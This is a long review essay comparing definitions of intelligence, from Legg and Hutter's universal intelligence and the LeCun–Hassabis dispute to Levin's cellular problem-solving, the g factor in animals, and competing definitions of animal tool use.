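Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has defined precisely what a natural one would be. In the most ambitious attempt they discuss, Markus Müller tried to single out some machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the mathematics had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short translation program to run on some agreed machine, but then people have to choose the agreed machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the choice as one between ways of encoding programs, and suggests that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine. This may well be true, but humans would still have to judge which encoding seems natural.

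Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric", although they admit in the same paper that changing the machine can change how agents compare. Legg and Veness describe two sensible ways to choose the machine. One is to use a very simple machine, which would give most weight to small mathematical and logical problems. They say these problems would be more like some of the puzzles in IQ tests, so a measure meant to avoid human intelligence tests would somewhat resemble one.

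The other choice is a complicated machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge counts according to how often it comes up there. This need not favour humans, because gravity and solid objects affect crows too. But someone would still have to decide whose environment to copy, since crows and humans meet different challenges.

So the choice of machine depends on somebody's view of which environments matter, and that view may or may not reflect human preferences. This makes Legg and Hutter closer to Chollet than they first appear. He openly selects a range of tasks and says that it is human, while they select one indirectly when they choose the machine.

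In defence of the measure, Legg and Hutter say they expect switching between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also say that the ranking of simple agents doesn't depend much on which natural reference machine is chosen. This is plausible, but they do not prove it, and the later results show that it can't be true of every machine.

The second reply comes from Legg and Veness, who point out that AIXI would score well on any machine if agents could practise on sample environments before the test. The agents in Leike and Hutter's proofs get no practice, and a single uninformed choice can ruin them permanently. An exam like that would be a bad one, so it seems fair to let agents practise. But this reply is about AIXI, which nobody can build. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents, which include every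 real animal and computer program.

### A score that nobody can compute

Even if researchers agreed on which machine to use, nobody could calculate an agent's exact score, because the score depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment. Finding that program requires ruling out every shorter one, but some programs never stop running, and no general method can tell which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the measure's two major limitations.

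Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing some fixed set of tests, a person could build a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would likewise rather keep the ideal definition and look for better approximations to it. One option is to count running time as part of complexity, which makes the complexity computable. A short program that takes an enormous time to run would then no longer count as simple.

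Legg and Veness built an approximate test that uses randomly generated programs as environments. The programs are written in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Random bits produce short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample. The test cuts off any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in one round, and about 90% of programs stay within the limit. It also reverses the rewards half the time, so an agent acting at random should score zero.

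They chose a very simple machine because realistic ones are far harder to develop, and they chose BF because random programs in it are easy to generate. These are reasonable grounds for a first test, but they have little to do with what intelligence is. The choice of machine seems a bigger problem than the need to approximate, because a bigger sample and a faster computer will bring an estimate closer to the true score on BF but can't show that BF was the right machine.

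### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, reject both the human standard and universal intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.

People find walking easy and chess hard, but computers have had more trouble with walking. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is. Goldfeder and colleagues say Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. The paper argues that people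 feel their intelligence is general because they can't see their blind spots. For example, some animals find their way by echolocation, which people cannot do at a high level.

Goldfeder and colleagues also think Legg and Hutter's definition fails because it isn't feasible. They argue that no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment, and they cite the No Free Lunch theorem in support. Legg and Hutter had already said in 2007 that the theorem doesn't apply, because their formula deliberately gives problems unequal weights. The point about finite resources is correct, but it only shows that no real agent can get the top score, which isn't a reason to discard the measure.

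Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field should aim instead for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns something new. They say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they object to his calling human intelligence general and using humans as the benchmark.

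But their own definition mentions humans twice. The first half takes its tasks from what humans do and requires better-than-human performance on them. The second half adds tasks beyond those, but only ones that have "utility", which they leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible ways to define it, and people would decide both. A crow that learned new tasks extremely fast would not qualify unless it could also outperform people at everything people do, including chess and plumbing.

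This matters less if superhuman adaptable intelligence is a goal for engineers, which is mostly how Goldfeder and colleagues present it, because it makes sense for people to build machines that do things people find useful. But as a definition of intelligence for all species, it is less neutral than Legg and Hutter's.

The specialised systems that Goldfeder and colleagues admire also fit somewhat poorly with their emphasis on adaptability. One of their best examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. It is extremely skilled at that one task, but they want to measure how fast a system learns new ones. They suggest combining specialised systems into larger ones. In that case the larger system would be adaptable, or perhaps the people and methods that produce new specialised systems would be, while each specialised system could be as inflexible as Deep Blue.

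### LeCun and Hassabis on "general" intelligence

LeCun had already argued publicly in December 2025 that human intelligence is specialised. On a podcast, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

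Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as success across all computable environments. Hassabis calls a system "general" if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. But he accepts that any real, finite system has to specialise to some degree.

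In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if they are, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions (ways of matching outputs to inputs).

Humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, but the same is true of a crow or a data centre, so this limit can't show that humans are more specialised than anything else. Most of those functions also have no pattern and can only be memorised, so it would be odd to call people specialised because they can't learn them.

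Chess is better evidence for LeCun. The rules are simple and people have practised for centuries, yet they still play far below the level of machines. LeCun says this is because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. But this shows that people are weak at something they can learn, while generality is about how many different things they can learn. An agent could lose to a specialist at every task and still have a wider range than any of the specialists.

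Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is also weak. An ordinary laptop could carry out any computation with enough time and memory, but this doesn't make it intelligent, because somebody still has to write the program. Being able to run any program is different from being able to learn any task. If brains are general only with unlimited time and memory, the argument gives little reason to think that actual people, who have neither, are general.

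His argument from human achievements was stronger. He pointed out that brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. LeCun could reply that people invented chess to suit their own minds, but that reply doesn't work for the 747, because nobody designed the laws of aerodynamics to be easy for humans. Still, no single person worked out how to build a 747 from scratch, so the plane is better evidence of what people can do by sharing knowledge than of what one human brain can do.

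Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite minds specialise, and LeCun accepts in his paper that people can learn a wide range of "incredible things". They mainly disagree about whether that range is wide enough to be called "general", which no experiment can settle. The dispute still affects what developers aim for. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis's description of AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do, and they think this target is too narrow.

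### Newer definitions meant for any species

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, looks for a "species-agnostic" definition that does not depend on rewards. A program that generates pictures, for example, has no obvious environment or goal. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept after being given some. If a program is given drawings in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and judges can hardly tell its drawings from the real ones, it is intelligent with respect to that style. The judges can be people or programs, and Ng calls the largest difference they may find ε.

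A system is therefore intelligent at particular things. Ng cites an experiment in which pigeons learned to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. Four pigeons' combined judgement was on a par with that of specialist pathologists. On Ng's definition, the pigeons are highly intelligent at that task, although they cannot speak or write code. A system with more general intelligence can do the same for more concepts.

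The definition is so broad that it includes species, because they produce new generations of offspring. It also seems to include photocopiers, since a photocopier given a set of drawings produces more drawings that no judge could find much different from the originals. Ng allows memorisation to count as intelligence and might accept this result, but few other people would.

Ng does not leave humans out entirely either. Someone has to decide which concepts to test, and Ng says that the concepts people study most tend to meet human needs. Ng adds that human needs are only one of the environments that can make a concept important. That is fair, but Legg and Hutter could make the same point about their reference machine.

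Joseph Chen judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good scientific definition should be similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Similarity doesn't have to be complete. People once called whales and seals fish, but zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. If people did score poorly on Legg and Hutter's formula, its defenders could argue that this was like learning that whales aren't fish. To make that argument convincing, though, they would need to show that the formula had led to comparable discoveries.

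Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. Both parts are needed because even a perfect prediction is no use to an animal that can't act on it. The definition could apply to a person, a crow or a machine without taking any of them as the standard. A researcher using it to study Betty would want to know whether she expected the bent wire to lift the bucket or only found out by trying.

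It is hard to say what counts as a benefit. Using human goals would bring back the human standard. Using biological success would avoid that, but Legg and Hutter had noticed that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Chen could try to exclude bacteria by requiring prediction. But bacteria can swim towards food by following small changes in the chemicals around them, and it isn't obvious whether that involves predicting anything.

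## The case that intelligence is many abilities, found across living things

Legg and Hutter thought that measuring intelligence by survival would give bacteria too much credit, but the biologist Michael Levin, in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024), attributes memory, decision-making and anticipation to single cells, including microbes. Bridle goes further, writing that "everything is intelligent" in a passage quoted by The Marginalian.

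Supporters of the broad view agree that intelligence is many abilities, but they disagree about how to use the word. Levin and Bridle want to apply it to much more of nature. Desmond and Haslam think "intelligence" is a name people gave to a collection of human traits, and that biologists would do better to study how each species solves its own problems.

### Levin: the same goal by different means

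Following the psychologist William James, Levin defines intelligence as "the ability to reach the same goal by different means". He compares a bowling ball with a mouse on a bumpy landscape. Anyone who knows the shape of the ground can predict where the ball will roll, but to predict where the mouse will go, they also need to know what it wants and how the landscape looks to it.

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) say a system has a goal whenever treating it as goal-directed helps people to predict and control it, even if the goal isn't conscious. The goal also doesn't have to involve moving around. Levin imagines all the shapes a body could have as a space, in which the normal anatomy of the species is a destination. An embryo or a healing wound moves towards that destination and may find another way there if something knocks it off course.

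Levin thinks people miss this kind of problem-solving because their senses face outward. In *Bioelectric networks* he imagines people who could taste their own blood chemistry. He suggests they would naturally notice the clever things their livers and kidneys were doing.

### Newt kidneys and flatworm heads

Levin's best example is the newt kidney, where several cells normally join to form the wall of each small tube. When biologists make the cells much larger by giving the newt extra sets of chromosomes, fewer cells form each tube, but the tube is still the right width. If the cells are very large, a single cell bends around itself to make the whole tube. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) treats this switch from one molecular mechanism to another as intelligence in the group of cells.

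This fits James's definition very well, since the newt builds the same tube by different means. It is weaker evidence that the cells invented anything. Levin and Resnik list the newt as an example of "diversity", which means having several ways to reach a goal, and they note that these ways need not be new.

Planarian flatworms seem able to solve a problem that is new to them. In water containing barium, which disrupts the exchange of potassium that their cells depend on, their heads degenerate. By increasing the activity of only a handful of genes, the worms then grow new heads that can tolerate barium. Planarians don't meet barium in the wild, so *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) presents this as a sign that cells have a general ability to solve problems, including ones evolution didn't prepare them for.

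Betty's wire raised the same difficulty. A crow can apply an old routine to new material, and a flatworm might have an old response to some other stress that happens to work against barium. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how the cells arrive at the right genes, which Levin and Resnik present as a question for future research.

Levin also points to networks of genes that switch one another on and off. In computer models of these networks, his group found several kinds of learning, including the kind Pavlov found in dogs, in which a neutral signal comes to trigger a response after being paired with an effective one. He and Resnik also cite an experiment in which a treatment during the first 24 hours set off a year and a half of regrowth in a vertebrate's leg. They say that getting so much from so little effort is a sign that the researchers have found the right level at which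 to deal with the system. That may be so, but a match can also start a forest fire with little effort. The newts are better evidence, because they corrected for a change that should have spoiled the result.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, complain that Levin often leaves it unclear whether cells really have goals or only act as if they do. They propose a rough test, by which something is a candidate for having goals if it can keep itself going and reproduce after being moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Honey bee colonies pass, as do many cells and most whole organisms. Genes fail. Organs and most tissues also fail, because a surgeon has to connect them to a blood supply.

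By this test, a newt's kidney tube is a poor candidate for having goals, though its cells may be better candidates. Bourrat and Barron still allow biologists to talk about goals as a shorthand if it helps explain something and doesn't hide important details. Levin could probably accept that, since he defends such talk mainly because it is useful.

### Desmond and Haslam: a label on a bag of traits

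Desmond and Haslam warn that having a word for something doesn't guarantee that the thing exists. A few centuries ago, people used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they believed was in everything that burns, but there was no such substance. Desmond and Haslam think intelligence is more real than phlogiston. They compare it to a rainbow, which is real but appears only to someone standing in the right place, and whose colours depend on human eyes and on where a culture draws the line between blue and green.

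On this view, the traits people call intelligent go together in humans because of human history. Human ancestors were probably using tools by about 7 million years ago, when their line split from that of chimpanzees. They were making sharp stone tools by about 3.4 million years ago, and some form of speech probably appeared between 2 million and 500,000 years ago. Writing came only in the past 10,000 years. People alive today have inherited or learned all of these abilities.

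Someone who speaks in complex sentences can almost certainly plan dinner. Desmond and Haslam say we can infer this because language is a sign of a human, and humans are good at planning. A sea otter has a different history, so its tools are a poor guide to its other abilities.

They also suggest why people see intelligence in the otter at all. Early humans could not beat a leopard by strength, so it helped to notice which neighbours had found a way to survive one and to copy them. The brain attends most to what it failed to predict. People therefore became alert to solutions they did not expect, and they notice them in animals too. California ground squirrels chew up shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves, which disguises their scent, and people think this is clever. Nobody thinks the same squirrel is clever when it freezes in front of a car, but freezing is an inherited defence against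 predators that detect movement, and it usually works.

Surprise explains well why people call an animal intelligent, but it explains less about how they judge each other. Nobody is surprised when a chess grandmaster beats a beginner, yet people still think the grandmaster is intelligent. A judgement prompted by surprise can also be correct. *Portia* spiders plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even after losing sight of it. Desmond and Haslam accept that the spiders could do this long before anyone noticed. So even if "intelligence" depends on the observer, the separate abilities do not, and biologists can test for them.

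### One ability or many?

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, although Desmond and Haslam call the traits in the bag "independent". The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single underlying factor, *g*, for general intelligence. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, say that *g* accounts for about half of the variation in human scores across a wide range of tasks.

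A 2017 review by Burkart and co-authors examined the evidence for *g* in animals as well as people. Bruiger's *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021) quotes the review's summary of the human evidence, which says that *g* has a clear genetic basis, is associated with brain size, and helps to predict school results, job performance and survival. Bruiger also reports the main criticism, that *g* may be only a name for the correlations it is supposed to explain.

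Researchers look for *g* in animals by giving many members of one species a set of different tasks. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues did this with cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), because most earlier work had used rodents or compared whole groups of species. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers have reported *g* in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, and it typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in performance.

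Fairly weak links between tests can produce a figure this high. Suppose researchers use five tests and calculate the single summary score that captures as much of the variation as possible. If the tests were unrelated, this score would still capture 20%, since it could simply be the result of one of the five tests. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, it would capture (1 + 4 × 0.25) / 5, or 40%. Yet at that correlation, an animal's result on one test explains only about 6% of the variation in another.

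*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives 30% as the usual threshold for calling a factor *g*. In the five-test example, correlations of 0.125 would reach it, and in a small sample even unrelated tests might reach it by chance. Researchers also require every test to contribute in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely.

Even if animals reliably show *g*, a common factor in performance across tasks, it might not be general intelligence. Animals may do well on many tasks because they are good at learning associations, whereas people more often work out rules. Bold, curious animals may also get more practice at solving problems. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but calls it "only a statistical construct" until further work shows what it represents.

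*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the more basic point that *g* describes a population and doesn't measure how general any individual is. In a species whose members could only find seeds and remember where they hid them, the best finders might also be the best at remembering. A researcher who tested both abilities would then find a strong common factor, although no member of the species could do anything else.

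The evidence on *g* therefore gives little support to what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings on one scale. A mouse that beats other mice at one task will probably do fairly well at the next, but this is no basis for ranking mice against pigeons. Desmond and Haslam were wrong to call the traits independent, at least among individuals of the same species. Their argument about the otter still holds, because it concerns which abilities a species has at all.

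### Thermostats, plants and whether the word still excludes anything

A common objection to the expansive version is that a word is useless if it applies to everything. If everything is intelligent, telling someone that an octopus is intelligent gives them no information about the octopus. Bridle replies that defining intelligence as what humans do is the narrowest way anyone could think about it. That may be so, but a definition can be wider than that and still exclude some things.

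Bruiger's own definition has a similar problem. He says that in biology intelligence is the ability to survive, so all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". This definition excludes rocks, but it doesn't distinguish the intelligence of an octopus from that of a lettuce.

Levin and Resnik do set a minimum. They say a system needs persistence, meaning it keeps working towards a goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, meaning it can reach the goal from different starting points and someone can change the goal. A thermostat has both and a chunk of granite has neither. But a thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off seems to fail James's definition, because it has just one means of reaching its goal. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024) even looks for a minimal form of intelligence in sorting algorithms, the simple procedures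 computers use to put lists in order.

The argument over plants shows why people care which living things count as intelligent. Charles Darwin watched the tendrils of cucumber plants search for something to hold and then coil around it. Rees suggests that *Mimosa* plants, which fold their leaves when touched, may have memory even though they have no neurons. Levin and Resnik cite a 2020 paper by Calvo and co-authors titled *Plants are intelligent, here's how*. A sceptic could accept all the observations and still object to the words "memory" and "intelligence", because they suggest something like what happens in an animal's mind.

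This dispute is partly about the word "intelligence" and partly about what plants can do. A tendril that coils in the same way whenever it touches something shows little of the flexibility James had in mind, but a root that found different ways around different obstacles would show more. Levin and Resnik would settle the question by experiment, checking whether methods from the study of animal behaviour lead to new discoveries about plants. Desmond and Haslam are less interested in the result, and ask why it would matter if a daffodil won't learn to press a lever for a treat.

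Levin answers the objection by arguing that biologists should ask how much intelligence something has, and of what kind, rather than whether it is intelligent. He sorts systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A mechanic has to alter the parts of a clock, but anyone can reset a thermostat, train a dog, or reason with a person. He also compares systems by their "cognitive light cone", which *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* defines as the scale in space and time of the largest goal a system could pursue.

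A property that everything has can still be useful to measure, as temperature is, but we have no equivalent of a thermometer for intelligence. Levin and Resnik list 26 features that come with different degrees of intelligence, from persistence to morality, and a system may have some without the others. Calling a system intelligent therefore tells us very little unless we also know which of these features it has.

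The highest abilities on the list are also mostly things that people do, such as language, abstract thinking, emotional maturity and thinking about one's own thinking. Levin and Resnik do not require any of these for intelligence, but they still partly use a human standard when they rank them highest.

Levin is also closer to Desmond and Haslam than he first appears. In his essay, he says that when people call something a machine or a learning agent, they are announcing which tools they plan to use on it, not stating what it really is. If so, calling a cell intelligent is a much more modest claim than it sounds, and it too depends partly on the observer.

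### Does general intelligence help a species survive?

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the common belief in general intelligence as evolution's greatest success is unproven if success means lasting a long time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million, roughly 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, for at least 2.7 billion.

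These comparisons are somewhat unfair. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are whole groups of species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Klotz also admits to survivorship bias, since he picks simple lineages that lasted and many others may not have. The comparisons still show that a lineage can last an extremely long time without general intelligence.

Klotz then looks at mass extinctions. The one that killed the dinosaurs (apart from birds) 66 million years ago eliminated about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or in water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they moved into the niches the dinosaurs had left. Klotz finds it telling that palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. But they may simply not have tested for it, and no species at the time had anything like human intelligence.

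Studies of living animals give mixed results. Klotz cites studies showing that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, and that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. He concludes that a large brain can help an individual while endangering its species. That is possible, but the first finding is about birds and the second about mammals, so they don't show both effects in the same animals.

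His most worrying argument is that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He recognises the best objection, that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He replies that no species has yet saved itself this way, and that people seem to create man-made dangers faster than they learn to control them. It is too early to know whether he is right, because the evidence comes from one species and about a century of history.

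Klotz thinks AGI would have this problem even if its goals matched people's. Much of his biological evidence doesn't apply to AGI, because a computer program has no pregnancies or litters. His argument about self-made dangers might still apply, because it depends on what a powerful problem-solver can do to the world rather than on how its brain grew.

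## How widespread tool use is among animals, and what it shows about intelligence

Klotz judged lineages by how long they last, and by that measure cyanobacteria do far better than people. A more familiar argument that intelligence is common in nature is that many animals use tools. An otter cracking a shell with a stone looks clever in a way a bacterium doesn't, because people do the same kind of thing.

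Scientists once thought that only people used tools. *A Tool for Every Job* (Crain, Giray and Abramson, 2013) names Darwin among the researchers who saw tool use as a critical difference between humans and other animals. Biologists have since reported tool use in many kinds of animals, and some supporters of the broad view now cite it as evidence that intelligence isn't specially human. Their argument works only if tool use is common among animals and is a sign of intelligence.

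### Three definitions of tool use

Biologists do not agree on what tool use is. Crain and colleagues broke ten published definitions down into 19 criteria and found none that all ten share. The most common criterion, that the animal uses an object outside its own body, appears in seven.

Benjamin Beck's definition, from a catalogue of animal tool use he published in 1980, has been the most influential. It has four parts:

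- The animal uses an external object that isn't attached to anything.
- The object helps the animal to alter the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself more efficiently.
- The animal holds or carries the object during use or just before.
- The animal is responsible for orienting the object properly.

Beck used the example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a lever produces food. He didn't count the lever as a tool, because it is fixed to the box.

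Shumaker, Walkup and Beck revised the catalogue in 2011. Their new definition also allows attached objects that the animal can manipulate, and requires the animal to manipulate the tool directly. According to *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, the catalogue sorts cases into 22 kinds of action, such as throwing, pounding and reaching, and deliberately leaves questions about cognition aside. An animal can therefore appear in the catalogue whether or not it understands what it is doing.

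St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, thought Beck's word "condition" was too vague. A chimpanzee that puts on a researcher's hat has changed its own condition, but few people would call this tool use. Beck's definition also has trouble with a wild gorilla that used a stick to test the depth of the water it was wading through. Most people would call the stick a tool, although it didn't obviously alter anything.

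They therefore define tool use as controlling an external object that the animal can move freely, with one of two goals. The first is to alter the physical properties of a target through a "dynamic mechanical interaction", such as hitting or scraping it. The second is to affect the flow of information, either to the animal itself, as with the gorilla's stick, or to other animals, as when a gorilla tears up a sapling and waves it at an intruder. The animal doesn't have to succeed, so a vulture that drops a stone at an egg and misses has still used a tool.

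Even this careful definition is hard to apply consistently. St. Amant and Horton want to exclude a bird that pulls up an anchored string with food tied to the end, but include a bird that swings a hook on an anchored string to catch the handle of a bucket. In their appendix, however, they count the first case as tool use.

### Gulls, webs, nests and coconut shells

A gull that breaks a shell open by dropping it on a rock isn't using a tool under any of the three definitions, because the shell is what the gull wants to change and the gull doesn't manipulate the rock. St. Amant and Horton similarly reason that a chimpanzee pounding a nut on the ground uses no tool, because the nut is the target. An Egyptian vulture that drops a stone on an egg does use a tool, although it also gets its food by dropping something.

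An ordinary spider's web also doesn't qualify as a tool, because it is fixed in place and the spider doesn't wield it. But the ogre-faced spider makes a small web, holds it, and uses it to net prey. Crain and colleagues think this seems to satisfy the two later definitions, unless the web counts as part of the spider because the spider's body produced it.

Nests don't count as tools either. Beck excludes them because they are attached to something. St. Amant and Horton exclude them because building a nest only puts objects into a fixed arrangement, and they think a tool has to act on its target.

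An archerfish shoots drops of water at insects to knock them off their perches. Beck counts this as tool use, and St. Amant and Horton would too if drops of water are objects. They point out that Beck also counts an elephant spraying water on itself with its trunk to cool down. Few people would call it tool use when a chimpanzee cups water in its hand and splashes itself, but this arguably meets Beck's definition just as well.

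The hardest case is the veined octopus, which collects discarded coconut shells, carries them and assembles them into a shelter. Shumaker and his co-authors count this as tool use. St. Amant and Horton probably would not, since they exclude the case of a chimpanzee covering itself with cloth for warmth. But they accept the case of an orangutan hiding behind a detached branch, because the branch affects what other animals can see. Crain and colleagues object that by this logic many shelters would be tools.

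It isn't clear what Beck would say about the octopus. St. Amant and Horton report that he counted a hermit crab's borrowed shell as a tool, but Crain and colleagues cite him for the view that it isn't one, because the crab uses it all the time.

| Behaviour | Beck | Shumaker, Walkup and Beck | St. Amant and Horton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture drops a stone on an egg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gull drops a shell on a rock | No | No | No |
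| Spider waits in a fixed web | No | No | No |
| Spider nets prey with a web it holds | If the web is external | If the web is external | If the web is external |
| Bird builds a nest | No | No | No |
| Archerfish shoots water at an insect | Yes | Probably | If water is an object |
| Octopus carries coconut shells | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |

Beck's book lists 50 borderline cases of tool use, and St. Amant and Horton compared his verdicts with their own. Beck's definition accepts 26 of the cases and theirs accepts 23, but the two definitions disagree about 11. Beck accepts seven that St. Amant and Horton reject, including a chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach food and a deer that collects mud on its antlers to attract a mate. They accept four that he rejects, but three of those are people using a rifle or a plough. The definitions disagree less about more typical behaviour, such as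 cracking nuts with a stone.

Hardly anyone disputes that chimpanzees use tools. Disputes are more often about octopuses, spiders, crabs and fish, the animals that make tool use look so widespread. A stricter definition of tool use would probably remove some of the animals least like people but leave the list of tool-using primates much the same.

Some wrasses, a kind of fish, hold a shell in their mouth and pound it on a particular rock until it opens. Sea otters often rest a stone on their body and pound a shell against it. Crain and colleagues call these behaviours virtually identical, but under all three definitions only the otter is a tool user, because only the otter moves the stone. They add that this difference may only reflect the limits of a wrasse's body. An animal without paws can't easily hold a shell and a stone at once.

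Crain and colleagues propose their own definition, which requires the "deliberate and directed use of a selected object" for an intermediate task that serves the animal's goal. The object can be fixed in place, so the wrasse qualifies, and presumably the gull does too if it chooses its rock. Beavers qualify because their dams flood an area, which protects them from predators. The octopus doesn't qualify because its coconut shells are the shelter itself, and it doesn't use them to make anything else. This definition is fairer to animals without hands, but many people would find it strange to count a beaver's dam as a tool but not a portable coconut shell.

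Having several definitions of tool use would be workable if biologists always said which one they were using. Crain and colleagues looked at 100 publications on animal tool use from 1887 to 2009 and found that they used 18 different definitions, and that fewer than half clearly cited one. Crain and colleagues warn that researchers may be tempted to choose whichever definition suits their animal. *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (2025) reports that biologists still have no consensus and that researchers often avoid citing any definition in recent studies.

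### Many lineages, few species

*Tool use as adaptation* (Biro, Haslam and Rutz, 2013) takes its figures from a comprehensive catalogue that lists tool users in four phyla, the broadest groups of animals: echinoderms, arthropods, molluscs and chordates. These tool users belong to nine classes: sea urchins, insects, spiders, crabs, snails, octopuses, fish, birds and mammals. Biologists estimate that in several of these classes, tool use evolved separately from one to several tens of times.

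But biologists have documented tool use in less than 1% of animal genera (groups of closely related species). The share of species is smaller still, because a genus counts even if only one of its species uses tools.

Tool use can evolve many times and occur in many classes of animals, yet still be rare. Suppose there are nine classes with 1,000 genera each, and five genera in every class have separately evolved tool use. Every class then has tool users, and tool use has evolved 45 times, but only 45 of the 9,000 genera, or 0.5%, use tools. Counting classes makes tool use look common because a class is counted even if only one of its species uses tools.

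Tool use is widespread in the sense that many distantly related animals do it, but most animals do not. In *Why is tool use rare in animals?*, Hunt, Gray and Taylor (2013) describe it as widespread across the animal kingdom but relatively rare. The recent review *Impacted Bones* also calls it relatively rare, although researchers have seen it to some extent in all the great apes and in capuchins, macaques and baboons.

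The true share of genera with tool users is surely higher than the documented one, since nobody has watched most species closely, especially underwater, where animals are hard to observe. But even if biologists have missed nine tool-using genera for every one they have found, tool use would still be rare, with fewer than one genus in ten having a tool user.

Far fewer species are known to use tools routinely. Biro and colleagues list those known in 2013 to use tools habitually to get food in the wild: orangutans, chimpanzees, capuchins, long-tailed macaques, bottlenose dolphins, sea otters, woodpecker finches, New Caledonian crows and green-backed herons. The heron is a doubtful case. It throws bait such as bread or biscuit into the water to attract fish, but St. Amant and Horton think it has too little control over the scattered crumbs for them to count as a tool.

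### Why so few animals use tools

Few animals use tools, which is odd if tools are so helpful. Hansell and Ruxton suggested in 2008 that tools are rare because animals would benefit from them in few situations. Hunt and colleagues reply that animals have an "excess of opportunity". Termites and wood-boring larvae, for example, are rich foods that are extremely hard to reach without a tool.

The reply shows that food is available, but using a tool must also benefit the animal more than whatever it would otherwise be doing. An animal that can fill its stomach with fruit may gain little by poking at a log. Biro and colleagues describe work by Sanz and Morgan, who studied one community of chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo over several years. The chimpanzees used tools when termites, ants and honey were available, and did not use them more when their preferred fruits were scarce, so opportunity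 seems to have mattered more than need.

There is little evidence that tools help animals have more young, which is what matters for evolution. In Shark Bay, Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges on their snouts while they search for food, and others never do. Researchers compared long-term records of the two groups' calves and found no difference. Biro and colleagues knew of no other study that had measured this directly, even though biologists have followed some chimpanzee communities for decades.

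This result comes from only one population of dolphins, and Biro and colleagues suggest that sponging might be beneficial because other dolphins don't do it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that tools must be a great advantage. If they often aren't, an animal's failure to use them is weak evidence about its intelligence.

An animal's body and habitat also affect whether it uses tools. Biro and colleagues note that aquatic animals are shaped mainly for streamlining, which limits how well they can handle objects. Water also makes pounding less effective, and there is little to pick up away from the bottom, so a very intelligent animal that lived in open water might never use a tool.

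### Veronika the cow

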